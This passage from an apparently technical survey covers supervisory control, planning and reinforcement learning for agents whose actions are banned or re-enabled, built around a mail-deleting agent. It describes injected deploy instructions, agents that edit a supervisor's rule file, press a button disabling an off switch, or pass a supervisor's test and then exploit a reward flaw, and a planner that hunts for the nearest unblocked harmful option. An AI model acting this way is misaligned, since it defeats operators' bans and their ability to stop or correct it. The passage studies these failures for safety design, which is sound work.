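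#### The cost of refusals

In the original theory, a disabled event doesn't occur. But a language model whose tool call fails may propose the same call again, and each attempt uses another inference call. Gu and Zhu show that a supervisor that disables as little as possible can therefore lead to many extra inference calls.

In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a room where a forbidden action is available. It proposes entering the room with probability $a$ and, once inside, proposes the forbidden action with probability $b$. The expected number of calls is

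$$1 + \frac{a}{1-b} \quad\text{if the supervisor allows entry}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-a} \quad\text{if it does not}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$, allowing entry takes 51 calls on average and disabling it takes 2, so disabling a harmless action can prevent many later refusals. With $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, however, disabling entry takes 100 calls and allowing it takes 2. Both supervisors are safe, but choosing between them using a wrong estimate of the agent's habits can add many calls.

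These formulas assume that the agent's probabilities stay the same after a refusal. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real model may adapt, keep repeating the refused call, or give up on the task.

#### A simulated attack

Gu and Zhu also simulated attacks in which an injected instruction tells the agent to deploy at once. They used a script in place of a language model and ran 10,000 episodes for each attack probability from 0 to 50%. Their system prevented every unauthorised deployment and completed every task. It refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per episode. Without the system, about 15% of episodes had an unauthorised deployment even with no attack, because the script sometimes tried to deploy too early. A classifier that blocked only injected proposals didn't prevent these early deployments.

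The simulation adds little to the proof, since the system can't start a rollout without an unused approval, whatever the script proposes. It also included no incidents, so it didn't test whether the supervisor would refuse to publish during a freeze.

### What the guarantee assumes

As in ATL-D, the guarantee applies to the real system only if the model is correct. Gu and Zhu give examples of errors that could defeat their own supervisor. The initial state might include an approval that nobody gave, or the interface might misclassify a command to delete the production database as one to delete the staging database. The designer might also forget to list a credential leak among the forbidden states.

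The supervisor also has to identify events correctly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information, so a rule that depends on this can fail even if the supervisor follows it perfectly. Gu and Zhu's supervisor doesn't judge the content of permitted actions, so if a human approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, the agent can deploy it.

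Finally, the agent must not be able to alter or bypass the supervisor. If the mail agent can edit the supervisor's rules, the model must include that editing as an event, and the supervisor must be able to disable it. If the agent can delete messages through a script that the supervisor can't block, deletion is uncontrollable. Uncontrollable events can then lead from the initial state to the loss of the message, so $K^{\uparrow}$ is empty and no supervisor can guarantee the message's safety.

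### When the supervisor can't observe everything

So far the supervisor has observed every event. Under partial observation, some events are invisible to it or look the same as others, and it must make the same decision after any two runs it can't tell apart. A requirement is observable if the supervisor can still make the right decision every time. For a nonempty $K$ that contains every prefix of each of its runs, a supervisor that enforces exactly $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is both controllable and observable. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) also starts from this result.

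Suppose the mail supervisor isn't notified when the administrator switches the purge off. The supervisor then can't distinguish the initial state from the one where the trash action is safe, so it has to disable the action in both. The message stays safe, but the supervisor can never re-enable the action.

There may also be no single best supervisor. Suppose a message has one copy in the mailbox and another in the archive, and the agent can delete either. A supervisor that observes both deletions can let the agent delete one copy and then protect the other. But suppose it can block deletions from the archive but can't observe them. If it allows them, it must protect the mailbox copy from the start, because the archive copy may already be gone. If it blocks them, the agent can safely delete the mailbox copy. Neither option allows everything the other does, and allowing both deletions could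 lose the message.

Ramadge and Wonham suggest using a stronger condition called normality, under which the supervisor can always tell from its observations whether the run so far is acceptable. A largest controllable and normal set of runs always exists, though it may exclude some safe runs. In this example, it allows deletion from the archive and protects the mailbox copy. Finding the best supervisor under partial observation is NP-complete or harder in general, which makes this compromise more attractive.

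Gu and Zhu leave partial observation of the system's state to future work. Their guarantee requires the supervisor to be notified of every modelled incident before it permits the next action, and they suggest checking for a freeze before each release. The mail supervisor could check the server's purge setting before each decision about the trash. If the purge is off, the supervisor can enable the trash again, and the purge will stay off because the administrator's switch is permanent. A freeze can begin at any moment, so Gu and Zhu also require that no outside event occur between the supervisor's decision and the action.

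## Planning around a disabled action

A supervisor limits which actions can occur, but the agent's planner chooses among those that remain. To predict what an agent will do after an operator disables one of its actions, we have to look at the planning problem the agent is solving.

In classical planning, the agent knows the initial state and every action has certain effects. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, define a planning task as $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of facts, $A$ is a set of actions, $I$ contains the facts that are true at the start, and $G$ contains those that must be true at the end. A state $s$ is the set of facts true at a given time. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathit{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true $\mathit{add}(a)$, facts it makes false $\mathit{del}(a)$, and a cost. The agent can execute $a$ in $s$ if $\mathit{pre}(a)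 \subseteq s$, and the next state is

$$\gamma(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathit{del}(a)) \cup \mathit{add}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from $I$ and that ends in a state containing $G$. An optimal plan has the lowest total cost.

For the mail agent, let the goal be $\mathit{out}(m)$ for each of the 40 messages that have to leave the mailbox. The agent has three actions for each message:

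| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathit{delete}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | $\mathit{out}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | 1 |
| $\mathit{trash}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | $\mathit{out}(m)$, $\mathit{intrash}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | 2 |
| $\mathit{archive}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | $\mathit{out}(m)$, $\mathit{archived}(m)$ | $\mathit{inbox}(m)$ | 3 |

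An action type $T$ is a set of these actions. Deletion, for example, is the set of all 40 actions $\mathit{delete}(m)$.

### What happens to the plans

Let $\Pi(A)$ be the set of plans that use actions from $A$. Disabling $T$ leaves the agent with $A \setminus T$. Whether a sequence is a plan depends only on $I$, $G$ and the actions in the sequence, so the remaining plans are exactly the old plans that never use $T$:

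$$\Pi(A \setminus T) = \{\pi \in \Pi(A) : \pi \text{ contains no action from } T\}.$$

Disabling an action type never creates a new plan. It can't lower the optimal cost either, because every plan that remains was already available before.

The same equation shows that re-enabling $T$ never invalidates a plan. But the current plan may now be less efficient than another available plan, as when the mail agent is archiving messages and the operator allows deletion again. An agent that replans only when its plan stops working will keep the less efficient one. Re-enabling $T$ restores the original set of plans exactly, but the agent may not return to the plan it originally chose.

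An operator may prefer to restrict an action type, for instance by allowing deletion only for messages more than a year old. Pozanco and colleagues prove that an operator can add preconditions to an action, remove facts that it makes true, or add to the facts it makes false, without creating a plan. Their proof assumes that preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, also allow preconditions that require a fact to be false, and with such preconditions the result can fail. Suppose the agent can archive only while no backup is running. If the operator changes another action so that it no longer starts a backup, archiving can become possible.

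Disabling an action can make the agent carry out a harmful plan that it would otherwise have passed over, even though disabling creates no new plans. If archiving had been the agent's first choice and the operator had disabled it to save storage, the agent would have started deleting messages.

### Actions the agent can't do without

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines an action landmark as an action that every valid plan must execute. Similarly, an action type is a landmark if every plan contains at least one action of that type. By the equation above, $\Pi(A \setminus T)$ is empty exactly when every plan in $\Pi(A)$ uses $T$. So if the goal is reachable with $A$, $T$ is a landmark exactly when disabling it makes the goal unreachable.

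An action type can be a landmark even if none of its individual actions is. If the agent had to remove any 40 of 100 messages and could remove them only by archiving, it would have to archive some messages but no particular one. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes the same situation for facts. If a box can travel in either of two planes, it has to be in one of them at some point, but it doesn't matter which.

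Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) uses a faster test that misses some landmarks. The test removes every action that makes the fact true and ignores whatever the other actions make false. If the goal is unreachable even in this easier task, the fact is a landmark. An operator can run the same test with an action type removed instead. If the goal is unreachable, disabling that type would stop the agent from doing its job. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

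An operator can also use landmarks to check whether disabling a single action type would prevent a harm. The operator describes the harm as a goal and looks for plans that reach it. If an action type is a landmark for that goal, disabling it prevents the harm. When the harm is losing a message, neither deleting the message nor moving it to the trash is a landmark, because either action alone is enough to lose it.

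### The nearest unblocked strategy

The mail agent's optimal plan changes as the operator disables more actions:

| Disabled | Optimal plan | Cost | What happens to the messages | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Delete 40 messages | 40 | They disappear at once. | None |
| Deletion | Move 40 messages to the trash | 80 | The server purges them within 30 days. | None |
| Deletion and trash | Archive 40 messages | 120 | They survive. | Archiving |

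The planner doesn't take the purge into account, because the purge isn't one of the agent's actions and happens after the plan ends. The supervisor in the previous section disabled the trash only because its model included the purge. Here, banning only deletion would have worked if moving a message to the trash had cost 4 instead of 2. But the costs measure the agent's effort, so an operator can't count on the harmless action having the next-lowest cost.

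Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If someone penalises or forbids a planner's best option $X$, the next best may be a very similar $X'$ that the ban doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, and when its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the known drugs, and it considers researching a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take it. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of another option. Eventually, its programmers can no longer edit it against its will.

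The article gives three conditions for expecting this. The AI must search for whatever achieves its goal, the domain must be too rich for people to list all the similar options, and the AI must lack a complete specification of what people value. The mail agent meets the first and third conditions but not the second, since an operator can easily check three actions. If the agent could also run scripts, the operator could no longer be sure of having found every way to lose a message.

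Pozanco and colleagues' experiments show that patches can fail even in small, completely described domains. In their tasks, the goal describes a flawed state, such as an application that a company has both approved and escalated for review. Every plan is a way for the flaw to occur, so the aim is to make the task unsolvable while changing the actions as little as possible. One method finds 10 plans and computes the smallest set of changes that blocks them all. In 50 of the 90 test tasks, these changes left another plan open. On the synthetic tasks, the method always succeeded when there were 8 plans in total and never when there were 16 or more.

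The number of changes depended on how many separate routes led to the flaw. In many standard planning problems, one change at a landmark was enough, but the synthetic tasks with 16 plans needed 11. A cruder method succeeded on all 90 tasks by picking one fact in the flawed state and changing every action that could make it true. A company that designs its own approval process can make such changes, but the mail operator can't stop deletion from destroying a message.

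In a comment on the Arbital article, a reader addressed as Paul replies that the argument mainly counts against one design, a system that maximises a goal subject to improvised penalties. He thinks people are unlikely to build such systems because the approach "looks totally doomed". This is a reasonable objection to the story about happiness, but an operator who keeps a cost-minimising planner and bans its tools one at a time is using the same approach on a smaller scale.

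Arbital recommends listing the strategies an AI may use instead of those it may not. The mail operator could allow only archiving, and every other action, including any tool installed later, would stay disabled until someone approved it. This protects against unforeseen substitutes, but it also blocks harmless actions that nobody has approved yet. An approved action can still have harmful uses, such as archiving messages in a folder that strangers can read.

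### Constraining outcomes

An operator can avoid listing actions altogether by forbidding the outcome. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. Their remedy is a constraint called *dont-disturb*:

$$\textit{dont-disturb}(\mathit{written\_to\_tape}(f) \vee \mathit{isa}(f, \mathit{file})).$$

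The condition in brackets means that $f$ is on tape or still exists as a file. If it is true of a file at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. The planner checks each action before adding it. If deleting a file would violate the constraint, the planner can back the file up first or look for a different action. If no safe plan exists, the agent should refuse the task.

For the mail agent, the operator could require $\textit{dont-disturb}(\mathit{inbox}(m) \vee \mathit{archived}(m))$. Deleting messages or moving them to the trash would violate this constraint, so the agent archives them, even though the operator never named deletion or the trash. The constraint also covers any new tool that removes messages, provided its description correctly includes that effect.

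The constraint's wording matters, however. If the operator required only that each message still exist on the server, the agent could move messages to the trash, because the purge that later destroys them isn't one of its actions. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change and has complete, correct information about the initial state. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that systems in the open world inevitably have incomplete models. If the mail agent's model doesn't represent whether strangers can read a message, the operator can't write a constraint that protects the message's privacy.

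Such constraints can also slow planning, because a planner may explore many states before it finds that none of them leads to a safe plan. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reduce this problem by learning during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition. In their experiments, such techniques often did better than only discarding states where the condition was already true.

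### Penalising side effects

A designer can add an outcome's harm to the cost of a plan instead of forbidding the outcome. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define side effects by how a plan affects what other agents can do, and use an ordinary cost-minimising planner to find plans with small side effects. For the mail agent, this would mean penalising plans that leave the user unable to read old messages.

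Suppose each lost message adds a penalty $p$. If the model includes the purge, the totals for the three actions are $1 + p$, $2 + p$ and 3, so the agent archives when $p$ is greater than 2. If the model leaves out the purge, the total for the trash is only 2, and the agent uses it when $p$ is greater than 1. Raising the penalty further doesn't help, because messages in the trash don't count as lost in the model.

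A penalty can also fail when costs change. With $p = 5$, deletion costs 6 per message. If the cost of archiving rises from 3 to 10, the agent goes back to deleting.

Many methods measure side effects by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that this can discourage the agent from pursuing its goal, or encourage it to undo the result afterwards. If the mail agent had done nothing, the mailbox would still be full, so a planner that minimised differences from that baseline might clear the mailbox and then move the messages back.

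### Asking before changing the plan

The agent could also consult the operator whenever a ban changes its plan. Arbital mentions an AI that keeps checking new policies with its users, and says this might prevent the disaster at the end of the happiness story. After the ban on deletion, the mail agent would report that it now planned to move 40 messages to the trash, and the operator could refuse.

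This works only if the operator recognises the harm. "Move 40 messages to the trash" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know about the purge. The designer also has to decide which changes require a question, because an operator who receives dozens of questions a day may start approving changes without reading the questions. Arbital warns against relying on this remedy, since it also requires an AI that doesn't deceive its programmers and doesn't do anything disastrous before they can correct it.

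### When the ban arrives halfway

Suppose the mail agent has deleted 15 of the 40 messages when the operator disables deletion. The remaining steps in its plan are all deletions, so it needs another way to remove the other 25. It can plan from its current state as if starting a new task, or repair the old plan by keeping the parts that still work.

Nebel and Koehler show that repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one. They ask whether a new task has a plan that keeps at least $k$ steps of an old one. In general, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a task has a plan at all. But for some restricted kinds of task, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time, while the repair problem is NP-complete. The extra difficulty comes from trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible instead of accepting any plan that works. Nebel and Koehler compare this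 to belief revision, where changing a theory as little as possible is usually harder than drawing conclusions from it.

The result holds even if the old and new tasks differ by a single fact in the goal or the initial state. If every delete action has the precondition $\mathit{enabled}$, an operator can disable deletion by removing that one fact from the current state. Nebel and Koehler don't prove that repairing a plan after this change is hard, but their result shows that a small change to a task doesn't guarantee an easy repair.

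When planning is NP-hard, reusing an old plan is not guaranteed to save computation in the worst case, even if the agent may keep any amount of it. An old plan can still be a useful starting point, and *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubíčková and Szeider, 2013) identifies situations in which reusing one is provably tractable.

Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many planned steps as possible makes sense only if abandoning them would cause problems, for example because other people have made arrangements around them. Keeping them also has a disadvantage for an operator who has just banned a harmful action, because they were chosen to support that action. Suppose the mail agent planned to flag 40 messages for removal and then delete them, but deletion is now banned. It can move flagged messages to the trash but can't archive them. The repair that keeps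 the most steps keeps all 40 flags and uses the trash, even if archiving would have taken less work.

### Steps the agent has already taken

Neither repair nor replanning brings back the 15 deleted messages. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that the cost of a late change depends on whether the agent can undo what it has already done. An agent can always discard its own reasoning and recent context, but it may be unable to reverse its effects on the world. They sort actions into four classes, shown here with examples from the mail agent:

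| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with a new requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | It doesn't change the outside world. | Reading a message | None |
| Reversible (R) | Another action undoes it exactly. | Archiving a message | The cost of undoing it, usually small |
| Compensable (K) | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a later action can make the result acceptable. | Emailing the user a wrong notice | The cost of a correction, always above zero |
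| Irreversible (X) | No remedy exists, or it costs too much. | Deleting a message with no backup | The agent can't fully satisfy the requirement. |

Zhai and colleagues' proof shows that the last column follows directly from the definitions, so a better planner can't reduce these costs once the agent has acted.

The effect of disabling an action also depends on what the operator requires. If the operator only forbids deletion from now on, the 15 earlier deletions don't violate the ban, and the agent has nothing to undo. If the operator requires that no message from the original mailbox be missing, the agent has already made that impossible. Re-enabling an action never creates a conflict with earlier steps, because it only removes a restriction.

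Irreversible actions don't always cause trouble for a planner. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives the example of inflating a flat tyre in a task with no action for deflating it. Neither the goal nor any other action needs the tyre to be flat, so inflating it can't leave the agent stuck. By the same reasoning, deleting a message is harmless if the only goal is to reduce the size of the mailbox. A constraint added later can make an irreversible action harmful if it makes the agent need something it has already destroyed.

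#### Where to roll back to

Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Revision Absorber. When a new requirement arrives, it searches the agent's past actions for the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the requirement. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for that action and later ones where possible, and then makes a new plan. They prove that rolling back to this point minimizes compensation and wasted work, provided that only compensable and irreversible actions determine whether the earlier steps fit the new requirement, and that rolling back further never reduces either quantity.

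The proof compares only points at which to cut the sequence. If the mail agent had deleted one message by mistake and then archived 39, a requirement that no message be lost would make the algorithm undo all 39 archiving steps, even though they comply with the requirement. An agent that could choose which steps to undo would keep the archiving steps.

The algorithm can also miss a harmful step that is still reversible. The agent can move a message out of the trash for 30 days before the purge, so trashing counts as reversible during that time. If the operator forbids trashing within those 30 days, the initial search ignores the messages already in the trash. The agent will restore them only if its new plan happens to include doing so, and after the purge it can't.

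#### Experiments with late changes

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a language-model agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user sends a change that contradicts it. For example, the agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. A separate language model scored each result from 1 to 5. The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per method:

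| Method | Mean quality | Quality for restrictive changes | Discarded steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 2.93 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 2.72 | 0.78 |
| Continue with the new instruction, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 1.69 | 0 |

Restrictive changes, such as a new budget limit, are the closest to disabling an action, although no run removed a tool. For these changes, adding the instruction without undoing anything scored little better than ignoring it, because the agent's earlier actions had already broken the new limit. The Revision Absorber discarded far fewer steps than a restart but used more tokens (the units of text a language model processes), averaging about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000.

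The results only partly support the argument about reversibility. When all the available tools were idempotent or reversible, the Revision Absorber scored 0.19 points below the agent that knew about the change from the start. The gap grew to 0.77 when three quarters of the tools were idempotent or reversible, but shrank to 0.44 when only a quarter were, though in theory it should have kept growing. The quality advantage also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Revision Absorber scored 2.07, almost the same as ignoring the change (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48.

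Zhai and colleagues conclude that designers can reduce the unavoidable losses only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. If the mail agent's instructions are likely to change, moving messages to the trash is therefore better than deleting them. If a ban arrives within 30 days, the messages will still be in the trash, but someone has to move them out before the purge.

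## Learning agents whose actions are overridden

Planners like those above work from a hand-written description of their actions. Other agents learn from experience which actions get good results. If an external check blocks some of a learning agent's actions, the blocks become part of its experience and can change what it learns to do.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P_S(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses $a$ in $s$. Many algorithms also learn a value $Q(s, a)$, the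 expected total discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and continuing from there.

### Chosen and executed actions

This model assumes that the agent executes whatever action it chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped the assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds an action selection function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. To represent a constraint that allows only the actions $A^C(s)$ in state $s$, they use

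$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z(s, \pi)} & \text{if } a \in A^C(s), \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z(s, \pi) = \sum_{a' \in A^C(s)} \pi(a' \mid s).$$

Suppose a mail agent's policy deletes a message with probability 0.8, archives it with probability 0.15 and moves it to the trash with probability 0.05. If the operator blocks deletion, the agent archives the message with probability 0.75 and moves it to the trash with probability 0.25. If the policy always deletes, $Z$ is zero and the formula gives no answer, so the designer also has to choose a fallback action.

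The function can depend on the whole policy as well as the current state. It can therefore describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's policy before letting it act, or physical damage that makes a robot's movements unreliable.

An agent that gains from avoiding such modifications can avoid them in two ways. It can steer toward states where the constraint doesn't apply, for example by switching off the supervisor's equipment. Or it can change its policy so that it doesn't trigger the constraint, for example by behaving well only where the supervisor tests it.

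### What different algorithms learn

Whether an agent does either of these depends on what its learning algorithm optimises. Three of the four objectives that Langlois and Everitt studied calculate the value of an action as

$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. They differ in how they calculate $V$:

| Objective | Value of the next state | Example algorithm | Response to a constraint |
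|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The highest $Q(s', a')$ of any action | Q-learning | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | The average $Q(s', a')$ over the actions the policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it |
| Empirical policy value | The average $Q(s', a')$ over the actions the agent would execute | Empirical Sarsa | Takes it into account for later steps, but not the current one |
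| Reward maximisation | Not used; the algorithm compares the total rewards of whole policies | Evolution strategies | Takes it fully into account |

The function $P_A$ doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value. Their solution is therefore the policy that would be optimal if no one modified actions, even though the agent trained under the modifications. The equations for the empirical policy value may have no solution, because choosing an action with certainty can trigger a modification that makes another action look better.

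A small example shows the difference. Suppose the mail agent has to mark a message before deleting it. Marking costs nothing, deleting and archiving still cost 1 and 3, and the agent can't archive a marked message. The operator bans deletion, and from then on, when the agent tries to delete a message, a check sends it to a human reviewer instead, at a cost of 5. The agent can also edit the ban out of the check's rule file at a cost of 1. Without discounting, the total costs are:

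| Course of action | Cost if the agent ignores the ban | Actual cost under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the message, then try to delete it | 1 | 5 |
| Archive the message | 3 | 3 |
| Edit the rule file, then mark and delete | 2 | 2 |

An agent that ignores the ban marks the message and receives a penalty of 5. It has no reason to edit the rule file, because it estimates that this would only add 1 to the penalty. An agent that maximises reward edits the file. An agent that uses the empirical policy value also edits it, because it expects the check to intervene at the next step.

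#### Safely interruptible agents

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had obtained a narrower result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), for interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa called Safe Sarsa ignore such interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa does not.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* then found the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments. It suggested that the difference arises because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is currently following ("on-policy" learning), while Q-learning learns the value of the best policy, whichever policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to this explanation because it learns on-policy but still ignores modifications.

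*Corrigibility Transformation* criticises Orseau and Armstrong's approach for working only if the model's states exclude the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Their result therefore does not cover an agent that can reason about its own off switch.

### Testing the four objectives

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in small simulated environments. In the first, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent starts the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

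Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
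| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would have an expected reward of 1.8, but no algorithm learned to do this. Evolution strategies got the highest reward by passing the supervisor's test and then exploiting a flaw in the reward outside the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts to exploit the flaw reveal it to the supervisor.

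Two other environments are adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions are random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents thus disregard changes to their actions in both environments, which is desirable when the change comes from an off switch but not when it is self-inflicted damage.

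The last environment has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and mostly executes those to which the policy gives low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly, divided its choices between the two better actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation of this result to future work, so their results can't be used to predict how algorithms of this kind respond to a constraint.

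### Re-enabling an action the agent has learned about

For simple agents that store each value as a separate entry in a table, Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning algorithm updates only the entry for the action that the agent executed at each step. If the mail agent tries to delete a message and the check sends it to a reviewer, the algorithm updates the entry for "send to reviewer" and leaves the entry for deletion unchanged. Langlois and Everitt don't study what happens when a constraint ends, but this implies that the agent can go straight back to deleting when the operator re-enables deletion, even if the old value is out of date by then.

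The result is different if the program records the action that the agent *chose*. The agent then learns that choosing deletion leads to a cost of 5. If each update moves the estimated cost of deletion a tenth of the way toward the latest result, seven blocked attempts raise it from 1 to about 3.1, and archiving soon looks better. When the operator lifts the ban, the agent goes on archiving and won't find out that deletion works again unless it happens to try it. Restoration thus depends on which action the program records. A designer might still want to record the chosen action, because in the whisky experiment Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky.

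The convergence proofs also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which is possible if interruptions happen only some of the time but not if an action is permanently banned. If the operator bans deletion before training starts, its entry keeps the value the programmer gave it. Suppose all entries start at zero and every other action has led to negative rewards. Deletion then has the highest value, so when the operator enables it, the agent will choose it without ever having tried it.

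### Running a policy without its mask

Most modern agents use a neural network instead of a table. The network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Designers often block an action with a mask, which replaces the action's score with a very large negative number so that its probability is practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, examined what masking does to learning. In their example, four actions have a score of 1 each, and the mask blocks the third. If the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, training changes the four scores in proportion to

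$$(0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33).$$

Like the untouched entry in the table, the masked action's score doesn't change, but its probability still can, because it depends on all the scores. If the agent makes this update in full and the designer then removes the mask, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.16, 0.23 and 0.16. The third action is now more likely than the second and fourth only because the mask kept its score fixed while theirs fell. A policy trained before the mask was applied would have the same problem, so removing a mask does not in general restore the old policy.

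Huang and Ontañón also tested agents in a simple strategy game, in which a worker collects resources and brings them back to a base. They masked commands to units that the agent didn't control or that didn't exist, trained the agents, and then ran them without the mask:

| Map size | Average reward with the mask | Average reward after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
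| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the two largest maps, the agents without a mask spent at least 150 of up to 200 steps giving commands to invalid units. They still did much better than agents that had trained without a mask and were penalized for each invalid command. Those agents earned at most 1 on average on any map larger than 4 × 4.

A later test in other environments found a much larger drop. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents with masks in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. Their best masked-only agent scored 45.6 with the correct mask and −0.9 without it. In a simpler environment where the agent must open doors, scores fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The paper lists the lower scores under "predicted masks", but the masked-only agents were not trained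 to predict masks, so poor predictions may account for part of the drop.

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to a gap in what the network learns. If a mask always rules out opening a door where there isn't one, training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing places with a door from places without one. While the mask is still on, they therefore train the network to predict which actions are valid, and at the end of training these predictions replace the mask. Agents trained this way scored 43.2 in Craftax with predicted masks and 48.8 with correct ones. In this work, "valid" means both possible and safe, so a designer could in principle use the same method for a ban, provided the safety rule can be learned from what the agent observes.

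The experiments show that a masked agent may never learn to respect the constraint on its own, and may start breaking it as soon as the mask is removed. Neither experiment shows what happens when an operator re-enables a useful action, because the masked actions were still invalid after the mask was removed and choosing them could only waste time.

#### Penalties instead of masks

Zabounidis and colleagues also show why training that penalises an action can be hard to reverse. States share the network's weights, so lowering an action's score in some states also lowers it in similar states that the agent has never visited. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of an action in a state where it is valid but which the agent has not yet reached is at most

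$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with each training step. In Craftax, an agent can go down a staircase only when it is standing on one. During training without a mask, the probability of choosing this action on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent was reaching staircases often enough to relearn the action's value.

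If an operator penalises an agent for deleting messages in one folder, the agent may stop deleting messages in other folders too. Ending the penalty doesn't reverse this, because the agent has to delete messages to learn that deletion is worthwhile again, and it now hardly ever does.

### Ignoring a ban or planning around it

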